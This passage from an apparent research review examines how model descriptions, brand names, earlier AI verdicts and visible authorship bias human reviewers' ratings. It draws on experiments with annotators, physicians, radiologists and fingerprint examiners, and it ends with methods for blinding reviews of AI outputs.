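After each task, participants said whether the model had fallen short of their expectations, met them or exceeded them. Morabito and colleagues compared these answers with how much each person's rating of the model had changed. They made the same comparison for the quality of the finished work, which GPT-5 scored, and for the change in participants' confidence that they could do the tasks with the model. The figures are standardised coefficients, which here equal correlations:

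| | Change in usefulness rating | Change in intelligence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations met | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Change in confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Quality of the work | −0.01 | 0.11 |

The coefficients for expectations and confidence were highly significant, and those for quality were not. Morabito and colleagues conclude that users' impressions change because of their experience with the model rather than what they produce with it.

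The link with expectations is less surprising than it looks, because someone who says that a model exceeded their expectations is already saying that their opinion of it has improved. Morabito and colleagues reply that the two measures were taken on different scales and at different times, and that one is about a single task while the other is about the whole session. These differences rule out a purely arithmetical link, but the two questions still have much the same meaning.

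The result for quality also does not show that users ignored the quality of their work. Someone who reads that they have GPT-5, gets GPT-5 and produces excellent work may rate the model highly both before and after. Because their rating has not changed, their case weakens any correlation between quality and change in rating, even if the quality of the work is why their final rating is high. The paper does not report how quality related to final ratings.

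The quality scores were also noisy. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.30 with the average scores of three human raters, who did not know which model or description a participant had been given. The correlation was 0.58 for pictures but only 0.17 for job messages and 0.16 for funny phrases. The human raters did not agree with each other much either, since people find different things funny. Scores this noisy would correlate only weakly with participants' ratings even if quality did influence those ratings.

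### How claims change the way people use a model

A claim about a model can affect its ratings in two ways. People may judge the same output differently, or they may use the model differently and so get different output. Only the first effect is possible when reviewers score existing answers. When people work with the model themselves, researchers can separate the two effects by giving the finished work to judges who have not seen the claim. Any difference in those judges' scores must come from how people used the model.

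Morabito and colleagues' quality scores serve this purpose, because GPT-5 saw only the work and the task instructions. Each step up in the model's true capability raised the quality of the work by 0.44 standard deviations (*p* = 0.0006). Each step from underselling the model to describing it accurately to overselling it was associated with a gain of 0.14 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.28).

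However, these results are too imprecise to conclude that the description made no difference to quality. Those figures imply that, among people using the same model, oversold participants produced work 0.28 standard deviations better than undersold participants did, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.5. Compared with underselling, overselling could therefore have improved the work moderately or worsened it slightly. The margin is wide partly because most oversold participants had weak models, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the description from that of the model. Morabito and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bangerl and colleagues (2025) in which misjudging an AI's creativity did affect what people produced with it.

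The three groups did use the models differently, most clearly when inventing funny phrases. Oversold participants sent more messages, which were shorter and more often plain commands such as "Try again". Undersold participants wrote longer messages that built on the model's suggestions. Oversold participants also submitted phrases closer to the model's own wording, with an average similarity of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for undersold participants.

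Morabito and colleagues attribute these differences to the descriptions, but the models are an equally good explanation. The oversold group had weaker models, and the comparisons of messages do not adjust for this. A person whose model keeps suggesting lists of unrelated nouns has reason to type "Try again", whatever they have read about it. Everyone also did the phrase task last, so the differences may have been larger there because the task was more open-ended or because frustration had built up.

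Claims probably affect performance more when people have to decide whether to accept an AI's answer. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and its user, working alone, is right 60% of the time. A user who believes the model is nearly perfect will accept every answer and be right 70% of the time, while one who believes it is poor will ignore it and stay at 60%. Morabito and colleagues point out that in tasks like this an effect on trust is almost automatically an effect on performance. If the user is right 80% of the time alone, believing that the model is nearly perfect lowers their accuracy to 70%.

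### Physicians who did and did not know the source

Experts might be less easily swayed by what they know about a source. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026) studied five physicians at an Israeli hospital who needed answers to difficult questions about their own patients. The physicians rated answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and from OpenEvidence, a system built for medicine, first knowing which model had produced each answer and later without knowing. The median rating was 4.0 out of 5 both times (*p* = 0.90).

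It would be a mistake to conclude that knowing the source had no effect, because much else changed between the stages:

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Source known to the physician | Yes | No |
| Who questioned the models | The physician, with up to ten questions per case | A trained researcher |
| Clinical cases | 25 | 25 different ones |
| Form of the answers | Unedited | Standard layout, length and style |
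| Human-written answers included | No | Yes, one in four |
| Citations per model answer | 3.4 | 14.5 |

Ben Shitrit and colleagues had expected physicians to be more satisfied with answers they had obtained themselves. Questioning a model directly lets physicians follow up on whatever is unclear, which could raise satisfaction, but knowing that the answer came from a machine could lower it. If both effects were real and about equal, the ratings would be the same. The answers also differed a good deal. Those in the second stage cited over four times as many sources, but a smaller share of the sources that existed were relevant (86% compared with 99%).

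The study was also small. Each stage had 75 ratings from only five physicians, so one unusually strict or generous physician could have a large influence on the results. A cleaner test would show the answers physicians obtained in the first stage to other physicians, some with the model's name and some without it.

Satisfaction may have been the wrong thing to measure. About 65% of the sources o1 cited did not exist, while OpenEvidence invented none, yet the physicians were no less satisfied with o1. If satisfaction doesn't fall when most of the references are made up, it is unlikely to show whether knowing which AI system wrote an answer makes physicians better or worse at judging it.

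The second stage allowed a fairer comparison, because the physicians judged human and machine answers to the same questions without knowing which were which. They rated the human-written answers higher for reliability, new information and clarity, though the overall scores did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.10). Since there were eight criteria, one or more of those three differences could be due to chance.

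### What does a name do by itself?

There is only weak evidence that human reviewers rate a famous model higher because of its name, though the effect is plausible and often assumed. The experiments with people that come closest to testing it all either changed something besides the name or had no comparison without names.

Morabito and colleagues showed participants test scores and a release year as well as a name, and any of these could have changed what they expected. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 24 students on a digital circuits course compared answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The students always knew which model had written each answer, because the researchers wanted to include the influence of brands on trust and preference. But no group judged the same answers without names.

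*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, by Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, reports a July 2025 experiment with 1,502 American adults. Participants saw advice about cholesterol, chest pain and egg freezing that was attributed to a human nurse, ChatGPT or an "AI nurse" trained on medical data. They found the advice more credible when it was attributed to the human nurse than to either AI. According to PsyPost's *People trust human nurses more than AI*, they trusted the "AI nurse" no more than ChatGPT.

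With about 500 people in each group, the comparison would usually detect a difference of 0.18 standard deviations or more, so ratings of the two AI sources probably did not differ by much overall. But participants also read that ChatGPT was a general-purpose system not built for clinical use. The familiar name may have raised trust while that description lowered it. The advice itself mattered about as much as the source, and sometimes more. People found advice that matched common sense more credible than accurate advice that went against it, especially when the patient had chest pain.

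The evidence is more direct for language models used as judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the scores they gave changed when researchers swapped the names ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. This doesn't show that people would respond the same way.

A suitable experiment with people would be simple but large. Researchers could collect a few dozen answers of varying quality and show each one under a famous model's name, an obscure model's name and no name, with each reviewer seeing only one of these conditions. If a famous name changed ratings by 0.12 standard deviations, half the AI label's effect on ratings of creative writing, the researchers would need about 1,100 independent ratings for each name to detect it.

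### Are public leaderboards affected?

Morabito and colleagues go further than their experiment supports when they conclude that users' votes on public leaderboards measure the management of expectations "at least as much as the model itself". On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the best-known leaderboard that ranks models by such votes, people usually compare answers from two unnamed models and learn the names only after voting. Participants in the experiment knew, or thought they knew, which model they had. They also rated one model by itself, so those disappointed by an oversold model had no rival answer to compare it with.

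Hiding model names removes the influence of expectations only if voters can't identify the models, as Morabito and colleagues acknowledge. Some voters may recognise a model from its style or ask it what it is. Suppose two models are equally good, one voter in ten recognises the more famous one, and recognition raises those voters' chance of choosing it from 50% to 64%. The famous model would then win 51.4% of the votes. On the Elo scale, which some leaderboards use to rate models, that is a lead of about 10 points, which would matter only between models that were already close together.

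Morabito and colleagues recommend that people who collect user ratings either hide the model's identity or measure users' expectations beforehand. This matters more for satisfaction surveys and in-product rating buttons, because those users normally know whose product they are rating and have often seen it advertised.

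## What happens when reviewers see an earlier verdict?

A model's name and its developer's claims suggest how good its outputs usually are, but an earlier verdict gives reviewers a direct answer about the output they are judging. For example, a grader may see that an automatic checker has marked an answer wrong, or an annotator may start from labels filled in by a language model. Both crowdworkers and specialists often adopt such verdicts, including wrong ones.

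Anchoring is the pull that a previously seen value or answer has on someone's judgement. In the classic demonstration, described in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Their estimates were 25% if the wheel had stopped at 10 and 45% if it had stopped at 65. The paper also found a similar pull in language models used as judges.

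The wheel had nothing to do with the question, so its influence could only be a mistake. But an earlier verdict usually comes from a person or program that has examined the output, so following it may be sensible. A reviewer who changes their mind after seeing the verdict has not necessarily been misled.

### Annotators who saw a model's suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how far people follow a language model's suggestions when they label text. Social scientists use such labels to find which themes come up in interviews, and AI researchers use them as answer keys for testing models. The experiment's 410 annotators, recruited through Prolific, produced over 7,000 annotations. Most of them read quotes from New Yorkers discussing COVID-19 and vaccination, and decided which of 20 labels applied, such as "Not wanting to get the virus". Five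 people labelled each of the 200 quotes, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

Each annotator was in one of four groups. The control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw GPT-4's labels after the words "Suggested tags", and a third saw them after "Suggested tags from AI". The fourth group saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted on the form. Annotators in every group could choose other labels.

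The table shows what share of GPT-4's labels the annotators also chose. The ranges cover the three ways of presenting the suggestions.

| Annotators who had to choose a label | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions visible |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions endorsed about twice as many of its labels by majority vote as annotators who did not. Unanimous support was most common when the labels were already highlighted, perhaps because accepting a highlighted label takes less effort than finding it on the form.

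Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI made almost no difference to how long they took or how helpful they found the suggestions. They spent 78.8 seconds on each quote, compared with 78 seconds when the source was not stated. By contrast, people give lower ratings to stories and medical advice when these are labelled as AI-generated. The source may have mattered less here because annotators could compare each suggestion with a short quote. They may also have assumed that "Suggested tags" came from software even when nobody said so.

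Annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging between 66 and 79 seconds on each quote, compared with 54 seconds without them. But everyone who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were, which accounts for some of the added time. If the rating took more than 12 seconds, people with highlighted labels did the labelling itself faster than the control group.

Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the task better. Schroeder and colleagues tested basic understanding with questions on which nearly everyone in an earlier exercise had agreed, and found no significant difference between the groups. These questions could identify annotators who were not reading at all, but they were too easy to show whether annotators relied on GPT-4 for difficult quotes.

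*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) reports a similar effect on confidence among trainee radiologists who reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When trainees changed their confidence but not their diagnosis, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. Reviewers can therefore become more confident without finding anything new in the evidence.

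### How the suggestions raised GPT-4's own score

Schroeder and colleagues then used the annotators' majority labels as an answer key for GPT-4. They scored it with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's labels that the key confirms, and recall is the share of the key's labels that the model found. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

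F1 is 1 when the model's labels match the key exactly and 0 when none of them do.

The label "Basing decisions on data" shows how this works. Without suggestions, a majority of annotators gave it to only four quotes. The published scores imply that GPT-4 gave it to 18, including all four, so its precision was 22% (4 of 18), its recall was 100% and its F1 was 0.36. When annotators could see GPT-4's suggestions as text, the majority gave the label to 19 quotes, including 15 of GPT-4's 18. Measured against these new majority labels, GPT-4's unchanged labels had a precision of 83%, a recall of 79% and an F1 of 0.81.

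When the answer key came from people who had seen a model's suggestions, the model's average F1 across all 20 labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79 for GPT-4 and from 0.44 to 0.79 for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. This scoring is circular because each model's suggestions influenced the key used to score it. If annotators accepted every suggestion, even a very poor model would score 1.

The assisted key is not necessarily worse than the original. With 20 labels to consider, unaided annotators may have overlooked some that fitted, and GPT-4's labels may have helped assisted annotators catch them. GPT-4 and Llama each agreed more with each other (F1 of 0.62) than with unaided people. Perhaps both models found themes that people missed, or interpreted the labels in a way that people would not. The experiment cannot show which is true because it had no independent answer key. Experts who had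 not seen GPT-4's labels could have judged the disputed cases, such as the 14 quotes that only GPT-4 had labelled "Basing decisions on data".

The choice of answer key affects both GPT-4's score and the reasons found for these New Yorkers' decisions about vaccination. They rarely mentioned data according to the unaided labels, but according to the assisted labels they mentioned it as often as the wish to get back to normal.

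### Why agreement can mislead

Reviewers who all follow one earlier verdict agree perfectly but are no more accurate than that verdict. The effect is weaker when they follow it only some of the time.

Suppose two reviewers answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. Now suppose the second reviewer copies the first on half the questions and judges the rest independently. They always agree on the copied questions, and both are wrong on 20% of them.

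| | Independent | Second reviewer copies half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each reviewer | 80% | 80% |
| Questions on which they agree | 68% | 84% |
| Questions on which both are wrong | 4% | 12% |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 6% | 14% |

Neither reviewer's accuracy has changed, but an agreed answer is now more than twice as likely to be wrong. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement that corrects for chance, would not reveal the problem either. If half of the correct answers are "yes" and reviewers wrongly answer "yes" as often as they wrongly answer "no", copying raises kappa from 0.36 to 0.68.

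Something similar may happen in breast screening, where two radiologists often read each mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms on which a first reader had already marked suspicious areas. The first reader was either another radiologist or a commercial AI system. The AI system's maker employs one of the paper's authors. The two readings agreed 86.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71.

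The second readers did much worse when the first reader had missed a cancer. They missed the same cancer in 32 of 52 such readings (62%), compared with only 13 of 316 readings (4%) when the first reader had found it. If the two readers' errors had been independent, both rates would have been about 12%.

The first reader's influence is only one possible explanation for this gap. Two radiologists could easily miss the same small, faint tumours without seeing each other's marks. Sossavi and colleagues did not include another group of radiologists who read the mammograms without the first reader's marks, so they could not measure how many errors the readers would have shared anyway.

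### Fingerprint examiners and their own past decisions

Crowdworkers labelling ambiguous quotes might be unusually easy to influence, because they have little training and the task has no clear right answers. Experts should be more likely to notice when an earlier verdict is wrong. The strongest evidence on whether they do comes from fingerprint examination and radiology, where experts judge prints and images, not a chatbot's answers.

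In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) tested five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. They took archived pairs of prints that the same examiners had declared a match about five years earlier. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that every pair matched.

The examiners had agreed to be tested at some point during the year but did not know when. A colleague gave each of them a pair of fingerprints from their own past cases, as if it were ordinary work. The colleague said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in its investigation of the 2004 Madrid train bombings, which implied that the prints did not match. The examiners were to ignore this background and judge only the prints.

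Only one of the five still called the prints a match. Three now said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was not enough information to decide. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*, Charlton, who ran a police fingerprint laboratory in the UK, had told Dror not to waste his time because he was so sure examiners would not change their decisions.

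The experiment had no control group that re-examined the old prints without the false story. But examiners change roughly 10% of their conclusions anyway when they see the same prints again, a figure that Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) also cite. At that rate, the chance that at least four of five examiners would change their decisions is about 1 in 2,000. Even if these prints were difficult enough to raise the rate to 30%, the chance would be only about 3%. The false story therefore probably influenced the examiners.

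How often experts would change their decisions is much less certain. With only five examiners, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would do so runs from 28% to 99%. The story was also unusually persuasive, since the FBI had publicly admitted its mistake. In the experiment described earlier, examiners who heard that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi changed only 17% of their judgements.

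The actual Madrid case shows that matching verdicts can provide little reassurance. Several other fingerprint experts confirmed the FBI's first identification, and the authorities arrested an innocent man.

### Radiologists and wrong AI suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied 27 radiologists who classified mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard scale on which higher categories mean a stronger suspicion of cancer. The system suggested the right category in all of the first ten cases, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. It suggested the wrong category in 12 of the next 40.

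| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* reports that the very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, resisted wrong suggestions best but were still right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. When the suggestions were right, all three groups were about equally accurate, so a test with no wrong suggestions would have shown little of the benefit of experience.

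The difference between the two columns is larger than the harm done by wrong suggestions, because right suggestions probably helped. If inexperienced radiologists would have classified 60% of the cases correctly on their own, for example, right suggestions would have raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones would have lowered it by about 40. The published abstract gives no results for unaided reading, so it doesn't show how much of the 60-point difference came from each kind of suggestion. The right and wrong suggestions also accompanied different mammograms, some of which may have been harder to classify than others.

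*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to medical practice. It notes that the system was simulated, so the study measured how radiologists responded to supposed AI advice, not how they use a real product. Over months of use, radiologists might also lose trust in a system that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

### What happens when a real AI misses a cancer?

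More recent research has tested the same radiologists with and without working AI systems. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced readers from the NHS breast screening programme examined 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they examined the same mammograms using a commercial AI system that marked suspicious areas.

The test included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Readers found a median of 71% of these by themselves but only 39% with the AI. Although the AI had not labelled these breasts healthy, readers seem to have treated the missing mark as a verdict that they were. Some social media users similarly treat a missing AI label as a sign that a claim is true.

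Readers' results on 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked as suspicious complicate this explanation. The share of these cases they correctly cleared rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it, whereas simply following the AI would have led to more false alarms. The marks came with scores, and low scores may have reassured readers who would otherwise have been suspicious. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy case in which the AI's marks had scores of 35% or less. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the AI, and two did with it.

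Readers may also have become generally less willing to call anything suspicious in the second round. In signal detection terms, that would be a stricter criterion, which would both reduce false alarms and cause more missed cancers. Every reader worked without AI first and with it second, so repeating the test may have caused some of this change. Results for the 26 cancers the AI had found would help to separate these explanations. If readers found more of those cancers in the second round, a general reluctance to call cases suspicious would be a less likely cause.

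In a *European Radiology* study summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Pesapane and colleagues gave six breast radiologists 200 mammograms and introduced errors by secretly changing 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the altered advice before making their own judgement, they followed it in 36% of 180 cases. When they saw it afterwards, they abandoned a correct first judgement to follow it in 34% of another 180 cases.

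The second figure is the clearer evidence of harm, because a radiologist who sees wrong advice first might have made the same mistake without it. It probably also understates how often the radiologists gave up a correct judgement, because some of those 180 first judgements must have been wrong already. In this experiment, judging before seeing a verdict clearly did not fully protect the radiologists from wrong advice, though it may still help enough to be worthwhile.

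Both figures fell to about 17–18% when the AI displayed heatmaps of the areas that influenced its recommendation. Heatmaps may help radiologists notice when the AI's recommendation is based on the wrong area. But the heatmap session came last, so the radiologists may also have become more familiar with the cases or learned to distrust the AI.

An earlier verdict could also influence what an expert does without changing the diagnosis. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested trainee radiologists with AI estimates that were sometimes wrong. It scored the BI-RADS category and the recommended next step separately, and counted a trainee as swayed if either answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion. Scoring only the category would miss any trainee who classified a case correctly but chose the next step that the AI wrongly suggested.

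### How much does expertise protect?

Expertise usually reduces the effect of a wrong verdict, but it rarely seems to remove it. When altered advice came first, the least experienced radiologists in Pesapane and colleagues' study followed it in 42% of cases, and the most experienced did so in 30%. Each group contained only two people, so this difference alone is weak evidence, but it agrees with the clearer pattern among Dratsch and colleagues' 27 radiologists.

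In one experiment, very experienced readers did seem fully protected from the influence of false AI warnings. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which had false AI warnings of an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. On the scans with false warnings, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI, but only 7 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times.

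Thirty readings are too few to show that experts are completely protected from the influence of false warnings. The margin of error on the change is roughly 25 percentage points, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The result is still plausible, because the false warnings pointed to a specific place in the scan. Some marked harmless blood vessel features that can look like an aneurysm, and an expert who recognises such a feature has good reason to reject the warning.

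Missing a cancer that the AI has also missed is a different kind of mistake, because the reader has no false claim to examine and has to keep searching after the AI has found nothing. This may be why the NHS readers did so badly on these cases despite a median of 14 years' experience. A reviewer of AI-written text would be in a similar position when using an automatic checker that marks some errors in an answer and misses others. An expert may easily dismiss a false mark, yet read the unmarked paragraphs less carefully.

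Outside information seems to have the most influence when the evidence is hardest to check. Dror and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which an emotional context made students more likely to see a match between two fingerprints, but only when the prints were unclear. Experts can check more than beginners can, which should protect them in many cases. But when even experts are unsure, they have much the same reason as anyone else to rely on the earlier verdict.

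Inexperienced radiologists may also follow wrong advice more often because they are less sure of themselves, according to a suggestion by Dratsch and colleagues reported in Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. Deferring to the AI would be reasonable for someone who is less accurate than it is, but a general lack of confidence doesn't help them recognise the cases where the AI is wrong.

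Experts may be more sceptical of a machine's verdict than of a colleague's. In the breast screening experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, the second readers' odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high after an AI's first reading as after a human's, after adjustment for whether the first reading was right. But this doesn't show that they distrusted the AI, because its mistakes may have been easier to spot. For example, the second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about harmless masses.

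The researchers chose at random whether second readers would know who had made the first reading, so this comparison is a better test. Second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1% of readings when they knew the source and in 13.6% when they did not. The paper's abstract attributes the increase to learning that the first reader was an AI. However, the percentages match a comparison of all 440 readings with a known source against all 440 with a hidden one, and a radiologist had made about half of the first readings in each group. Knowing the source seems to have helped, but these figures do not show that the benefit came from knowing it was an AI.

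Scepticism also has drawbacks. Second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had found, and in all 13 cases the first reader was the AI. The final decisions were also less accurate after an AI's first reading than after a human's (80.8% compared with 85.0%), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms and the second readers did not correct enough of them.

### When an earlier verdict helps

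An accurate verdict can make reviewers' judgements much better. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* found that 13 readers detected 88.5% of abnormal findings with an AI's help and 54.2% without it. They also correctly cleared 87.9% of normal findings with help, compared with 80.7% without it. By the formula given earlier, these averages correspond to a rise in discrimination from about 1.0 to 2.4, so the readers became better at telling abnormal findings from normal ones, not just more willing to report a problem.

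Such gains can outweigh the harm from an AI's mistakes if the mistakes are rare enough. The NHS readers' detection of cancers fell by 32 points when the AI had missed them. If an AI missed one cancer in ten, that loss would lower overall detection by 3.2 points, and a gain of about 3.6 points on the other nine would offset it. The NHS test was much less favourable to the AI, because the researchers chose cases so that it had missed 14 of the 40 cancers.

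Seeing an earlier score may also help people who rate outputs on a scale. Kapetanovic and colleagues remark that earlier scores can aid calibration when individual ratings are noisy, though they experimented on language models and did not test this. For example, if two reviewers' scores have independent errors, each with a standard deviation of one point, the second reviewer can reduce theirs to 0.71 points by moving halfway towards the first reviewer's score.

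The benefit of seeing an earlier score depends on how accurate it is and how far the reviewer moves towards it. If the earlier score is typically off by two points, moving halfway towards it raises the reviewer's error to 1.12 points, while moving a fifth of the way lowers it to 0.89. Reviewers rarely know how accurate the earlier score is, so they cannot easily judge how far to move.

Seeing an earlier score can make a reviewer's own score more accurate while making the average of the two scores less accurate. If two scores are independent and equally noisy, their average has a typical error 0.71 times that of either score alone. If the second reviewer has moved halfway towards the first score, the first reviewer's error gets three-quarters of the weight in the average, and the typical error rises to 0.79 times that of a single independent score. Where reviewers mainly need to learn how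 a scale works, they could learn from scored examples of other outputs, without seeing a verdict on the output they are about to judge.

The same conflict arises when a second reviewer's job is to catch mistakes. Suppose an AI checker marks 1,000 answers and is right on 950 of them, and a human reviewer who is right 80% of the time then reviews them. Working independently, the human would disagree with the checker on 40 of its 50 errors. If the human copies the checker half the time, their accuracy rises from 80% to 87.5%, but they disagree with the checker on only 20 of its errors.

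Copying still improves the result if the human's answer is final and nobody looks at the checker's verdict separately. It makes the result worse if a third person examines every disagreement and can settle it correctly. An independent reviewer would send that person 230 disagreements, including 40 of the checker's errors. The reviewer who copies half the time would send 115, including 20 of the errors. That would halve the third person's work but leave 30 of the checker's errors uncorrected instead of 10.

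## What should be hidden from reviewers, and when should it be shown?

Hiding context is the most direct way to stop it from influencing a review. Reviewers can't copy a verdict they haven't seen, or mark an answer down because of a name they haven't been shown. But they need some context to do the job, and other context becomes useful once they have recorded their own judgement. Organisers must therefore decide what to remove, what to show from the start and what to show later.

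### How to blind a review of AI outputs

The organiser first removes everything that could reveal the source, including model and developer names, file names, time stamps and any sentence that identifies the chatbot. The organiser then gives each output its own random code. Using one code, such as "Model 1", for all of a model's outputs would not be enough, because a reviewer who found three mistakes by Model 1 would start to expect more.

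The organiser then shuffles the outputs so that one model's answers do not arrive in a block. If reviewers compare two answers side by side, the organiser should randomise which one appears on the left, since some people favour whichever they read first. Someone who is not a reviewer keeps the key that links codes to models hidden until all verdicts are final.

Whether to hide formatting depends on what reviewers are judging. One model may use headings and bullet points while another writes plain paragraphs. For a review of accuracy, the organiser can convert all the answers to the same layout without changing the words. Reviewers should see the original layout when they are judging how useful the answers are to ordinary users, because the layout is part of what the model produced.

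There is evidence from scientific peer review that hiding authors' names changes verdicts. In single-blind review, reviewers know who wrote a paper, but the authors don't know who reviewed it. In double-blind review, neither side knows who the other is. *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) compared the two at a computer science conference, where two reviewers of each kind judged every paper. Reviewers who could see the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors, with odds about 1.6 times as high, and they also favoured papers from top universities and companies.

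Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, sent reviewers a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known colleague. When only the laureate's name appeared, 23% of reviewers recommended rejection, compared with 48% when no name appeared and 65% when only the colleague's did. These effects are large, but they come from a single manuscript. Neither experiment shows that blind reviewers judged more accurately, because nobody knew how good the papers were.

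### How style and length give the source away

Removing names does little if reviewers recognise the writing. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT on 70 questions about drug treatment, nearly all from physicians, that an information centre at Hannover Medical School had already answered. The researchers deleted sentences such as "I am an artificial intelligence" and labelled ChatGPT's answer and the centre's answer A and B in random order. Of the three physicians who judged every pair, two identified ChatGPT's answer in all 70 pairs and one did so in 69.

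Length was an obvious clue to which answers were ChatGPT's, since they had a median of 186 words and the centre's had 77. The three physicians co-wrote the paper, so they knew that every pair contained one answer by ChatGPT, and they may have known from earlier research that its answers tend to be longer.

They preferred the centre's answer in at least 97% of pairs. They nearly always knew the source, so we can't tell how much of this preference was due to quality. Prejudice probably explains little of it, though. The median score for information was 5 out of 5 for the centre and 2 for ChatGPT, a much larger gap than labels usually produce. The 2023 version of ChatGPT used also made errors that would be wrong from any source, such as describing Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller.

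Reviewers can pick up on a style even if they don't know that AI is involved. Fujiki, Kodera and colleagues (2026), in *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality*, compared a customised version of GPT-4 with cardiologists on 71 questions about a heart disease. They did not tell the 13 physicians who judged the answers that half came from an AI, but 60 of the AI's answers contained a bulleted or numbered list, compared with 3 of the cardiologists'. Someone who sorted the answers only by whether they contained a list would have put 90% in the right group.

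The physicians preferred the AI's answer in over 80% of comparisons, but Fujiki and colleagues acknowledge that some may have guessed which one it was. The AI's numbered lists could also have affected the result directly, because a busy physician may prefer numbered points. Using the same layout for every answer would have removed both effects.

Length is harder to equalise, because changing an answer's length adds or removes content. Asking every model for answers of a certain length changes the task slightly, and it does not always work. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues (2025) told a model to keep its answers on cancer radiotherapy "very brief", but its median answer was still 36 words, about twice as long as the experts' answers.

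### Testing whether the blinding worked

The usual test is to ask reviewers who they think wrote each output. Dennstädt and colleagues did this with 50 questions from clinical practice, each answered by three senior radiation oncologists and by the model. The physician who had asked a question rated all four answers for quality and possible harm, then guessed whether each came from a person or an AI. These are the guesses, worked out from the published percentages:

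| True source | Guessed AI | Guessed human |
|---|---|---|
| Model (50 answers) | 36 (72%) | 14 (28%) |
| Experts (150 answers) | 33 (22%) | 117 (78%) |

The physicians were right about 153 of the 200 answers (76.5%), but guessing "human" every time would have been right for 75%. A better measure is the difference between the shares in the "Guessed AI" column, which is 72% − 22% = 50 percentage points. If the physicians couldn't tell the sources apart, they would have guessed "AI" about equally often for both, and the difference would be about zero. In the pharmacotherapy study, it was close to 100 percentage points.

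This difference also gives a rough estimate of how much bias remains:

remaining bias ≈ difference in guesses × effect of believing the label.

Suppose that believing an AI wrote an answer lowers its rating by 0.2 points. If blinded reviewers believe this of AI answers 50 percentage points more often than of human answers, their comparison still contains a bias of about 0.1 points, half of what reviewers who knew every source would show. In Dennstädt and colleagues' study, the experts averaged 3.63 and the model 3.38, so a bias of 0.1 would explain less than half of the 0.25-point gap.

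The estimate assumes that the guesses reflect what reviewers believed while rating. They may not, because a reviewer can guess "AI" just because the answer was poor. If one source really is worse, such guesses will be right more often than chance even when the reviewer had no idea of the source beforehand. Organisers should therefore ask for a reason with each guess. "It used bullet points" suggests that the reviewer recognised the source from the style, while "it got the dose wrong" suggests that the reviewer inferred it from the quality. Length seems to have influenced some guesses in the radiotherapy study, since physicians were less likely to recognise an expert's answer when it was long.

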